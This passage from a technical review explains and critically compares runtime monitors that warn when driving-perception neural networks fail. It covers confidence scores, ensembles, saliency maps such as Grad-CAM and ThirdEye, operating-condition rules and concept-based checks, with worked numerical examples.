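The network already outputs a confidence score, usually computed with softmax, a formula that uses only the differences between the network's raw outputs. If the raw outputs for three classes are 6, 2 and 1, the confidence in the first class is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹), or 0.98. This calculation doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data. The network learns to separate the known classes from each other, and an image of something else can lie far on one side of the boundary between them and so get a high confidence score.

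Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 images of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, the network assigned a confidence between 0.95 and 1 to one of the digits.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by a constant T greater than 1 before applying softmax. With T = 3, the confidence in the example above falls from 0.98 to 0.69. If the raw outputs are 4, 2 and 1, it falls from 0.84 to 0.53. In the tutorial's experiment, T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6 rejected many of the clothing images while maintaining performance on digits, but clothing alone is too narrow a test, according to the tutorial. Ferreira and colleagues write that such scores look promising for detecting unfamiliar images but seem to work less well for detecting the network's errors.

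A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so 90% of outputs with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Engineers can calibrate the score by adjusting the temperature T on labelled images, but it may not stay calibrated in other conditions. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten outputs with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong, and the score does not identify which ones.

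An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that estimates a network's error rate from its operating conditions. It groups frames by factors such as rain and darkness, and gives each group an error rate measured on labelled images. If the network missed 30 of 1,000 pedestrians in heavy rain, the measured rate is 3%, and the wrapper might report an upper limit of about 4% to allow for chance. An engineer can check this figure and use it in a safety calculation. But every frame in a group receives the same estimate, so the wrapper cannot identify which frames contain a pedestrian the network has missed.

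Ensembles provide information about individual frames. Developers train several networks, for example from different random starting values, and the monitor measures how much their outputs disagree. One way to do this uses entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the confidence in class j. Entropy is zero if one class receives all the confidence and highest if every class receives the same share. The monitor averages the networks' outputs, calculates the entropy of this average and subtracts the average entropy of the individual outputs. The result, called mutual information, measures their disagreement.

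Suppose two networks must decide whether an object is a pedestrian. If both give a confidence of 0.5, the entropy of the average is 0.69 and their disagreement, measured as mutual information, is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the disagreement is 0.64. The training data apparently did not determine how to classify such an image. Rahman and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which mutual information was a promising indicator of an approaching crash, and comparisons in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well.

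Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs repeatedly with different randomly chosen neurons switched off. If each run takes 30 ms, the example car can fit three into its 100 ms cycle, which is a small sample for measuring disagreement. A more serious problem is that networks often make the same confident errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with pairs of networks. If every member of an ensemble misses the same pedestrian, measuring disagreement won't reveal the error.

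Confidence scores also don't directly help when the software returns an empty list, because the list has no boxes and therefore no scores. However, the monitor could examine the candidate boxes that the software discarded.

### Another sensor

Another sensor can provide evidence of an object the network missed. Rahman and colleagues describe a LiDAR check for a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show road. The monitor uses the geometry of neighbouring LiDAR points to find the road boundaries near the vehicle. It labels the area between them as road and compares these labels with the network's output. If the monitor labels 1,000 pixels as road and the network marks only 700 of them, the two agree on 70% of those pixels, and the monitor can raise an alarm when this figure falls. The monitor thus estimates the network's accuracy during the drive without anyone labelling images.

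A second camera can provide a similar check. In another system that Rahman and colleagues describe, the monitor calculates where each object detected in one camera's image should appear in the other's. If the detector found nothing there, it may have missed the object. The check fails if the detector misses the object in both images, which may happen when low sun washes them out.

Ferreira and colleagues consider sensor comparisons very powerful, but mainly for questions of geometry. Simple sensor signals are not an adequate check on pure classification, such as reading a sign.

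### Checks over time

All of these checks can work on a single frame, but single errors are rarely the main danger. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that one wrong output does not directly cause an accident in a well-designed system, because engineers have removed single points of failure. Persistent errors are more dangerous because another part of the system may fail while they last.

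Kaakai and Raffi propose checks on three timescales. A present-time check tests whether the current input or output is within its permitted range. A near-past check examines a window of recent frames for patterns that no single frame can reveal, such as oscillation. A near-future check extends the current trend. For example, if a detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8 in successive frames, it will reach the threshold of 0.5 in three more frames if the trend continues. At 10 frames per second, raising the alarm at 0.8 instead of 0.5 gives the car an extra 0.3 seconds, or about 4 m at 50 km/h.

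They have published results only for the present-time checks, which they tested on a network that inspects photographs of welds at a Renault plant. They first determined the levels of brightness and blur at which the network's performance dropped sharply, then wrote rules to detect images outside those limits. An independent French testing institute evaluated the rules on 11,000 images. The rules detected 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were false. The institute counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld, so these figures do not measure how many inspection errors the rules would catch.

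### Predicting a collision

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a monitor that uses a short history to predict whether a car will collide within the next three seconds. The monitor reads the messages that the parts of the driving software exchange, rather than camera images. These messages contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands. A small neural network converts each type of message into a list of numbers and combines the lists into a description of the current moment. It then joins the last five descriptions, which cover about a quarter of a second, and calculates a collision risk between 0 and 1. The monitor has about 25,000 parameters and takes 2.5 ms on an ordinary processor.

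The researchers also automated the search for new training cases. They first calculate the monitor's average prediction error in each of a set of simulated drives. The search program then picks an earlier drive at random and creates a new one, either by making small changes to it or by choosing entirely new settings. Small changes are more likely if the monitor made large or very uneven errors in similar drives. After every 20 new drives, the program retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, so the search is based on the monitor's current performance. All the new cases are simulated.

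The tests of EvoEye used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed the simulated sensor data itself, so the tests included its perception errors. The two scenarios were a highway where other vehicles cut in and an intersection where the car had to cross traffic without a protected green light. The table shows results for individual frames, with each threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames in the validation data. "Dangerous" frames are those in the last three seconds before a collision.

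| Monitor | Dangerous frames caught, highway | Correct alarms, highway | Dangerous frames caught, intersection | Correct alarms, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder on the same messages | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| EvoEye, initial training | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| EvoEye, with random new cases | 42.6% | 23.2% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
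| EvoEye, with targeted new cases | 56.4% | 24.8% | 75.0% | 68.5% |

Time to collision is a simple rule that estimates how soon the car will hit an obstacle if both keep moving as they are. The autoencoder learned only from collision-free frames and raised an alarm when the messages looked unusual. Its weak results illustrate again that detecting unusual situations is different from detecting dangerous ones. The comparison did not include a saliency-based monitor.

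Targeted cases improved EvoEye more than the same six hours of random simulation. The difference was larger for the dangerous frames that the initial monitor had missed. On the highway, the monitor with targeted cases caught 31.2% of them, compared with 13.5% for the one with random cases.

Even before the additional training, EvoEye raised an alarm in all 25 highway drives that ended in a collision and in 98 of 99 such drives at the intersection. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. The highway median falls before the three-second window, at a moment that the researchers had labelled safe, so some of these early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision. The published percentages imply that EvoEye also raised at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 highway drives without a collision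 and in 26 of 33 at the intersection, so a car that braked at every alarm would brake in most drives.

In further tests, using one frame instead of five lowered EvoEye's F1 score from 30.1% to 22.5% on the highway and from 67.8% to 63.8% at the intersection. F1 combines the share of dangerous frames caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With five frames but only the perception messages, the scores were 28.3% and 62.0%, so most of the performance came from the list of detected obstacles and how it changed. Relying on this list limits what EvoEye can do about silent failures. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, the predicted paths and the driving plan leave the pedestrian out as well.

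## How can a saliency map warn that perception is about to fail?

A saliency map shows which part of the image led to a particular output, information that checks on the image, the network's internal values or its confidence do not provide. To use the map as a warning, engineers have to compute it while the car is driving, condense it into an alarm score and test whether the score rises before the network fails.

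### Computing a map with Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used saliency method for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where one learned feature, such as an edge or a leg-like shape, appears in the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because that layer's features are the most abstract that still have a position in the image.

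The engineer first chooses an output score y, such as the network's raw score for "pedestrian". The gradient of y with respect to a value in a feature map is the amount by which y would change, per unit, if that value rose slightly. The computer obtains these gradients in a backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from the output towards the input. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map Aₖ to get a weight:

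αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j),

where Z is the number of cells in the map. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and keeps only the positive part:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

Suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for the first map are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map's weight is −0.4.

| Cell | First map | Second map | Weighted sum | Saliency |
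|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The right-hand side of the image supports the output "pedestrian", most strongly at the bottom. The cells with negative sums count against "pedestrian" and probably belong to something else. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept such cells in their maps, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

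The resulting map is coarse because the last layer has only 14 × 14 cells in the networks that the researchers describe. If that grid were stretched over a full-HD image, each cell would measure about 137 by 77 pixels, and a pedestrian 85 pixels tall and 30 wide would fill only about a quarter of that area. Earlier layers usually have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers are much worse at distinguishing classes.

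### Attention weights in a transformer

Some researchers call saliency maps "attention maps", which can be confused with the attention weights inside a transformer. An image transformer divides the picture into patches, and each layer calculates weights that determine how much information every patch takes from every other patch. These weights are part of the normal computation, so reading them requires no backward pass. But they describe the flow of information within a layer, not the effect of a patch on the final score. A patch can have a large attention weight and still contribute little to the output if later layers don't use it. Grad-CAM instead starts from a chosen output, so it produces a different map for each one.

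*Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes BADAS-2.0, a system that anticipates collisions from driving videos. It builds heatmaps by combining attention weights from several late layers, and it gives recent frames more influence, so that each frame counts 61% as much as the one after it. The heatmap shows the viewer where the danger is, but the collision warning comes from the model's prediction.

### Turning a map into an alarm score

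The simplest alarm score is the map's mean intensity. Another is the average change per cell since the last frame. A third is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. For an object detector, the monitor can also calculate the share of the saliency that lies inside the detected box.

Suppose the example car's detector reports a pedestrian in the same box in two successive frames. The grids below show an invented saliency map for the previous frame and two possible maps for the current one, with the cells inside the box in bold. In the good detection, the network responds to the pedestrian. In the bad one, it responds to a shadow at the bottom of the image.

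| | Last frame | Current frame, good detection | Current frame, bad detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 **8 7** 0 | 0 **8 8** 0 | 1 **2 1** 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 **9 6** 1 | 1 **9 7** 0 | 0 **2 3** 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 6 9 8 3 |

In the good detection, the cells inside the box add up to 32 and the whole map to 36, so 89% of the saliency is inside the box. In the bad detection, the share is 8 out of 37, or 22%. To calculate the change between frames, the monitor subtracts the previous frame's map from the current one cell by cell, ignores the signs and averages the results. This gives 6/16, or 0.4, for the good detection and 49/16, or 3.1, for the bad one.

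An engineer can set the thresholds without examples of failures. Suppose that in 1,000 frames of normal driving, the change was below 1.5 in 990 frames and the share inside the box was above 60% in 990. With 1.5 and 60% as thresholds, each score would raise a false alarm on about 1% of normal frames, or about 360 times an hour at ten frames a second. The bad detection triggers both alarms and the good one triggers neither. Mean intensity would not have helped, because it is 2.3 in both cases.

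If the network keeps responding to the shadow, the next map will resemble the current one, so the change between maps falls back below its threshold although the output is still wrong. The share inside the box stays low. Both scores can also give false alarms. The change can rise when the car enters a bend, for example, and the share can be low when the network recognises a cyclist partly from the bicycle below the box.

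A high share of saliency on the relevant part of the scene does not prove that the output is right either, because the network can still be uncertain about what to do. *SPHINX* (2026), a method for finding and analysing failures of driving networks in simulation, therefore combines a measure of misplaced saliency with the network's uncertainty.

### Learning to predict steering errors

A second neural network can replace a fixed formula. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained one to monitor PilotNet, a small NVIDIA network that converts front-camera images directly into steering angles. They computed the saliency maps with VisualBackProp, which combines the feature maps of successive layers without using gradients.

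The second network had the same architecture as PilotNet. It took the saliency map as input and predicted PilotNet's error, the difference between the steering angle PilotNet chose and the correct one. A well-trained PilotNet makes too few large errors for another network to learn from, so the researchers used an undertrained version to produce the training maps. They counted errors above five degrees as unsafe and measured how many of these the monitor caught. As a baseline, they trained the same monitor on camera images.

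| Steering angle | Unsafe errors caught, saliency maps | Unsafe errors caught, camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves and made no difference in sharp turns. PilotNet steered worst in sharp turns and at intersections, possibly because it had no navigation data showing where the driver wanted to go. A monitor could catch many of these errors by detecting sharp turns from the camera image alone.

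Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary. They had only 54,000 images and did not add rain or fog. They gave no false-alarm rates, so part of the advantage on gentle curves could come from a monitor that predicts larger errors everywhere. They did not compare the maps with uncertainty estimates, because the only suitable earlier study had tested its method under very limited conditions.

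### ThirdEye

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested fixed formulas on a larger scale. The monitored network was DAVE-2, a steering network from the same NVIDIA publication as PilotNet. It drove a car around closed tracks in the Udacity simulator at a constant 30 mph, and leaving the track counted as a failure.

The maps came from SmoothGrad, which calculates the gradient of the steering angle with respect to every pixel. These gradients can fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps from several copies of the image, 20 in this case, each with different random noise added.

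ThirdEye computes one of three scores from the maps: mean intensity, change since the last frame, or reconstruction error. Its best version compares the highest score in a window of about one second with a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by fitting a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive and usually skewed data, to the scores from normal driving in sunshine. They chose the value that 5% of normal windows should exceed.

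The test contained 349 failures from three groups of drives. One group had severe weather or darkness, and another had milder rain, fog or snow. The third had sunny weather, but the researchers had introduced the kind of faults into the network that occur during development, such as wrongly labelled training data. This group accounted for two-thirds of the failures. The baseline was SelfOracle, an autoencoder that checks the camera images instead of the saliency maps. The table shows averages over the three groups and over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

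| Monitor | Failures predicted | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, mean intensity | 89% | 55% |
| ThirdEye, change since last frame | 99% | 44% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 96% | 44% |
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% |

Three seconds before the failure, the change score still predicted 98% of the failures, and SelfOracle predicted 75%. The difference was largest for the faulty networks, where ThirdEye predicted all failures three seconds ahead and SelfOracle only 54%. In one drive, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and continued straight off the road. The change score rose above its threshold a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle reacted only once the car had left the track. Until then the camera images showed an ordinary sunny road, so an image check had nothing unusual to detect. This is the best evidence in the study that a saliency map can contain information about a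 failure that the image does not.

Stocco and colleagues also report a 49% advantage over SelfOracle in F3, a score that combines the two columns of the table and gives more weight to predicted failures. This figure is probably too high. In severe weather, SelfOracle predicted 87% of failures and 23% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F3 of about 68%, not the published 33%. Averaging over different kinds of weather might explain some of the difference, but the paper gives the same 33% for another version of SelfOracle with different results. It is safer to compare the percentages of predicted failures and correct alarms.

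The false-alarm rate is another reason for caution. If 5% of one-second windows in normal driving exceed the threshold, the monitor raises 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. Even in a car that left the road as often as once an hour, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms in the table is much higher because the test drives contained many failures.

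It is also uncertain whether ThirdEye predicts failures or recognises difficult conditions. Stocco and colleagues say they counted false alarms in normal drives by the healthy network, but they also say they measured the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions. If they counted false alarms only in normal drives, a score that stayed high throughout a snowy lap would predict every failure in that lap without adding any false alarms. The same applies to a faulty network whose maps always look unusual. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the faulty networks were uncertain throughout, which would explain why predictions hardly got worse when made three seconds before a failure.

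### A comparison with uncertainty estimates

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye's change score with SelfOracle and two uncertainty estimates, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Two of the three researchers had also worked on ThirdEye. The study reused drives from the same three groups, this time with 265 failures. For the uncertainty estimates, the alarm score was the variance of the predicted steering angles. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported each monitor's results at its best one.

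| Monitor | Failures predicted | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change since last frame | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye did worse than in 2022 and SelfOracle's alarms were correct about twice as often. Grewal and colleagues attribute such shifts to a change in window length. The earlier study used 15 frames for every drive, although the recordings had different frame rates, and the new one adjusted the number of frames to each recording. A result that depends this much on window length is a weak basis for a safety claim.

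ThirdEye kept its advantage over SelfOracle with the faulty networks, predicting 95% of the failures compared with SelfOracle's 57%. In severe weather, both predicted about 95% of the failures, but only 19% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's. The ensemble of five did better than ThirdEye in severe weather, predicting every failure with 42% of its alarms correct, but it raised more false alarms than SelfOracle.

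The drives with faulty networks probably favoured the ensembles. The ensemble members were newly trained, healthy networks, which apparently scored images recorded while a faulty network was steering. None of them had the fault they were supposed to reveal, whereas in practice the members of an ensemble often share errors. However, the five-network ensemble also beat ThirdEye on the weather drives, where this objection does not apply because a healthy network was steering.

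Five ordinary copies of a small steering network therefore gave a better warning than a saliency map. ThirdEye still has one advantage: it works on an existing network without retraining. *XMutant* (2025) also reuses ThirdEye's change score in simulated tests of driving networks before release, where a slow calculation does less harm than on the road.

### From steering to detecting pedestrians

PilotNet and DAVE-2 are steering networks, so ThirdEye's 98% does not estimate how many missed pedestrians a saliency monitor would catch. A steering network returns one number for every image, so there is always an output to explain, whereas a pedestrian detector can return any number of boxes, including none. A steering error also usually has to build up over many frames before the car leaves the road, which gives the monitor time to react, but a detector can lose a pedestrian from one frame to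 the next.

A car that uses a separate detector has other software between the detector and the brakes. Cheng and colleagues, who built EvoEye, argue that inconsistencies between perception, prediction and planning can cause a collision even when no single network behaves abnormally. A saliency map of the detector would not warn of such a collision.

When a detector reports several pedestrians, plain Grad-CAM highlights all of them, because it explains the class and not the individual box. If one box contains a real pedestrian and another contains a shadow, much of the saliency lies in the first box, and the map cannot show what caused the second. *ODAM* (2023) presents a gradient method that produces a separate map for each detection. Such a map may still not reflect what the detector has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that the maps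 for SSD, an older detector, were insensitive to replacing its learned weights with random ones.

A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because the detector has reported no box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduces D-RISE, which can still produce a map. It masks random parts of the image and records how the detector's output changes. The user can specify any box, including one that the detector should have reported. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps. The network had therefore responded to the right features, and the error probably arose in a later step, such as the removal of overlapping boxes. An empty map would have suggested that the network had never learned the relevant features.

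In that analysis, the missing box came from labelled data, which a car does not have. A monitor could use the place where the detector last reported a pedestrian, but this would not help with a pedestrian the detector has never found. It could also examine the candidates that the software discarded. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, includes an image in which a detector missed a person. The nearest candidate box had "background" as its most likely class and "person" as the second. For another object, the detector had the right class, motorcycle, but with a confidence of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. A person analysing errors afterwards knows which candidate to examine, but a monitor in traffic would have to choose among many candidates, most of which really are background.

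*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) avoids this choice by starting from the feature maps. When a traffic-sign detector misses a sign, its feature maps usually still contain a strongly activated region at the sign's position. The monitor converts a feature map into a black-and-white grid and draws a box around each active region where the detector found nothing. A classifier then uses the features from that region to decide whether the detector has missed a sign. Grad-CAM also uses feature maps, but this monitor needs no gradients and therefore no backward pass. It cannot find a sign that produces no response in the feature maps.

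A second model can supply information that the detector lacks. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether a detector has missed any person in an image. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabeled images, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. Adding DINO gave better predictions than using the detector's features alone. A saliency map cannot add outside knowledge, because it is computed only from the detector and the image.

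A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so there is always an output to explain. If the network misses a pedestrian, it gives the pedestrian's pixels another label, such as "road", and a gradient map can show which parts of the image led to that label. However, the monitor would still need a way to single out those pixels from the thousands of others labelled "road".

### The computing time per frame

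Grewal and colleagues measured computing time on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. The ensemble of five needed 2.5 ms per image and the ensemble of 50 needed 17.7 ms. They describe ThirdEye as 105 times slower than ensembles but do not specify which size. ThirdEye would therefore take about 0.26 seconds per image if they meant five networks, or 1.9 seconds if they meant 50. Either would exceed the example car's cycle of 0.1 seconds, even though DAVE-2 is a very small network. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues had instead expected that uncertainty estimates might be too slow to run in real time.

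Much of ThirdEye's computing time probably comes from SmoothGrad's 20 noisy copies. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass, which the network performs anyway, and a backward pass as far as the last convolutional layer. Suppose that for the example car's detector a forward pass takes 30 ms, a complete backward pass takes 60 ms and Grad-CAM's partial backward pass takes 10 ms. If the computer runs all passes one after another, the methods compare as follows.

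| Method | Passes per frame | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 forward | 30 ms |
| Grad-CAM for one output | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 40 ms |
| Separate gradient maps for five boxes | 1 forward, 5 partial backward | 80 ms |
| SmoothGrad with 20 copies | 20 forward, 20 complete backward | 1,800 ms |
| Random masking with 1,000 masks | 1,000 forward | 30,000 ms |

These times are assumed, but the methods do differ in the number of passes they need. Gradient maps for a few boxes may fit into the cycle, although in a crowded street each additional pedestrian adds computing time. A graphics processor can work on many copies at once, which would shorten the last two times considerably but take capacity from the rest of the driving software. D-RISE is therefore a tool for analysing errors afterwards.

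Attention weights take less computation to obtain, because the transformer already calculates them in its forward pass. But FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, never stores the complete weights, so BADAS-2.0 has to switch it off to read them. This slows the transformer when the monitor needs a heatmap.

An engineer can also compute the map less often. Computing it for every fifth frame cuts the average load by four-fifths, but an alarm may come up to four frames late. The example car travels 5.6 m in that time, most of the 8 m margin it has when a pedestrian stands 20 m ahead.

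## Can concepts, operating conditions and stated reasons serve as warning signals?

A saliency map shows which part of the image an output came from, but someone still has to work out what is there and whether it should matter. Other explanation signals use terms that could appear in a safety requirement, such as "night", "leg", "pedestrian within 30 m" or "keep the lane". An engineer can read and question these signals, and a decision function can respond differently to a dark street than to a vanished pedestrian.

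### Operating conditions

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor to predict from the operating conditions whether a detector will miss an object. For each frame, the monitor receives the weather, road type, time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast. It uses nothing from inside the detector, so engineers can continue its training when they update the detector.

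Training sorts the frames into groups with similar conditions and produces one rule per group. A rule might read: if the frame resembles a clear night on a dark city street, expect a missed object. Conventional logic would need a sharp limit for "dark", and a tiny change in brightness could then reverse the verdict. Fuzzy logic instead gives each frame a degree of membership in the group, between 0 and 1:

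μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²).

Here o lists the conditions of the current frame, p is the average of the group's frames, and σ² measures how widely those frames are spread around the average.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose brightness is the only condition. One of the learned rules covers dark city streets with a brightness of about 18. If σ² is 100, a frame with a brightness of 26 has a membership of 1 / (1 + 64/100), or 0.61. Suppose a second group covers well-lit streets, with an average of 60 and a σ² of 400. The frame's membership there is 0.26. Each rule also contains a formula that predicts how likely an error is. If the two predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, the monitor can average them, with the memberships as weights:

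(0.61 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1) / (0.61 + 0.26) = 0.66.

With a threshold of 0.5, this frame raises an alarm. At a brightness of 40, the result falls to 0.30 and there is no alarm. The result decreases gradually as the street gets brighter, and an engineer can trace it to the rule that produced it.

The researchers used the YOLOv5x6 detector and photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of ordinary drives. Training on 6,127 images produced ten rules, two of which predicted unreliable detection, one for dark streets and the other for city streets on overcast days. However, another rule predicted reliable detection for city streets on snowy days. An engineer would want to investigate this difference before relying on the rules, and could do so because the rules are readable.

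For comparison, the researchers trained several standard classifiers on the same conditions. The table shows how the monitors handled dangerous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The paper gives only rates, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those rates.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | False alarms, share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4 of 10 | 43% |
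| Naive Bayes | 5 of 13 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 3 of 13 | 40% |
| Neural network | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 of 13 | 3% |

None of these monitors did clearly better than chance. The neural network raised an alarm in more than three-quarters of frames, so random alarms at that rate would have caught about 10 of the 13 misses. The fuzzy monitor raised so few alarms that it could easily have caught none by chance.

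The fuzzy monitor's advantage in this test was availability. Its safety gain was zero, although Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increased safety more than the competing monitors did. They argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded the two unreliable groups of conditions. However, the fuzzy monitor's published rates seem to fit the full validation set of 2,626 images rather than the 87% that met the permitted conditions.

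When the researchers counted every missed object as an error, dangerous or not, the fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the frames with errors. About 55% of its alarms were correct, while 41% of all frames contained an error, so the conditions carried only a little information about errors. Like an uncertainty wrapper, the rules assign nearly the same risk to all frames taken in similar conditions, and most errors in this test happened in conditions that the rules rated as reliable.

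A car would also have to determine the weather, road type and time of day with sensors or another classifier, which can be wrong. In BDD100K, people had labelled these conditions. Condition rules seem better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to use the detector on an unlit road at all, than to judging a single frame.

### Concepts inside the network

A pedestrian detector has no output for "leg", but its internal values may still indicate that a leg is present. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) used such values to check detectors against the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the values indicate a leg where the detector reports no person, the two contradict each other.

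To find a concept such as "leg", the researchers choose one layer of the trained detector. Each cell of this layer's grid holds one value per feature map. They run labelled images through the detector and note which cells lie on a leg. They then fit a small linear model,

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where z contains the cell's values, w contains one weight per feature map and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until c is close to 1 on legs and close to 0 elsewhere. The list of weights is a concept direction: the further a cell's values lie in this direction, the more "leg-like" they are. The detector itself stays unchanged.

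Suppose a layer has three feature maps, the weights are 2, −1 and 1, and b is −3. A cell with the values 2.5, 0.5 and 1 gives a sum of 2.5 and a c of 0.92, so it probably shows a leg. A cell with the values 0.5, 2 and 1 gives a sum of −3 and a c of 0.05.

The monitor then compares c with d, the confidence of any person box that covers the same place. If there is no box, d is zero. In one form of fuzzy logic, the statement "if there is a body part, there is a person" has a truth value of 1 − c + cd. The alarm score is 1 minus this value, or c(1 − d).

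| Location | Leg value c | Person confidence d | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg inside a person box | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Leg without a box | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Road without a box | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The monitor averages the scores over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and uses the highest average, so that single noisy pixels don't raise an alarm. It needs only the detector's normal forward pass and a little extra computation. Unlike an ordinary Grad-CAM map, it also works when the detector reports no box.

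Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule with five concepts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) on two detectors and a standard set of everyday photographs. The concept models located the body parts only roughly. Even with a tuned threshold, the overlap between the predicted and true areas was 14% to 44% of their combined area.

An image counted as faulty if the detector missed at least half the pixels in some window, so a box that was too small could also count. Given one faulty and one correct image, the monitor scored the faulty one higher about 70% of the time for EfficientDet, the smaller detector, and 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50% for guessing.

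For EfficientDet, the monitor could catch at least 98% of faulty images with at least 60% of its alarms correct. But the published scores suggest that nearly 60% of this detector's images were faulty, so an alarm on every image would have been correct almost as often. Alarms at a stricter threshold were more informative, with at least 95% correct, but the monitor was then guaranteed to catch only about one faulty image in ten.

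The researchers also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part. This rule could expose a shadow mistaken for a person, because a shadow has no eyes or arms. Such errors were rare, affecting 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, and the best F1 score was only about 25%.

A concept monitor depends on the internal values of the network it supervises. If glare has erased a pedestrian from those values, the monitor will not detect a leg and cannot flag that the network missed the pedestrian. The monitor's rules also contain assumptions about people's bodies, which Schwalbe and colleagues warn could make the protection unfair. For example, a rule that relies on visible legs would protect someone in a long coat or a wheelchair less well.

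The patterns among the low-scoring images may be the most useful result. EfficientDet tended to miss people whose faces were slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Developers can collect more training images of such cases. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) presents the rule as an example of offline verification, which is done before the car is on the road.

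### Concepts from text

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, avoided the work of labelling body parts by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers, and an image's list is close to that of a matching caption. The researchers fitted a linear formula that converts an image classifier's internal values into CLIP's numbers. They could then calculate whether the classifier's representation of a truck was closer to "wheels" or to "ears".

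With 18 concepts there are 324 such comparisons, which form a grid of zeros and ones. The monitor compares the grid for a new image with typical grids for correct and incorrect outputs, and raises an alarm if it is closer to those for incorrect outputs. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) had earlier introduced a language for writing such comparisons as rules and proposed using them at runtime.

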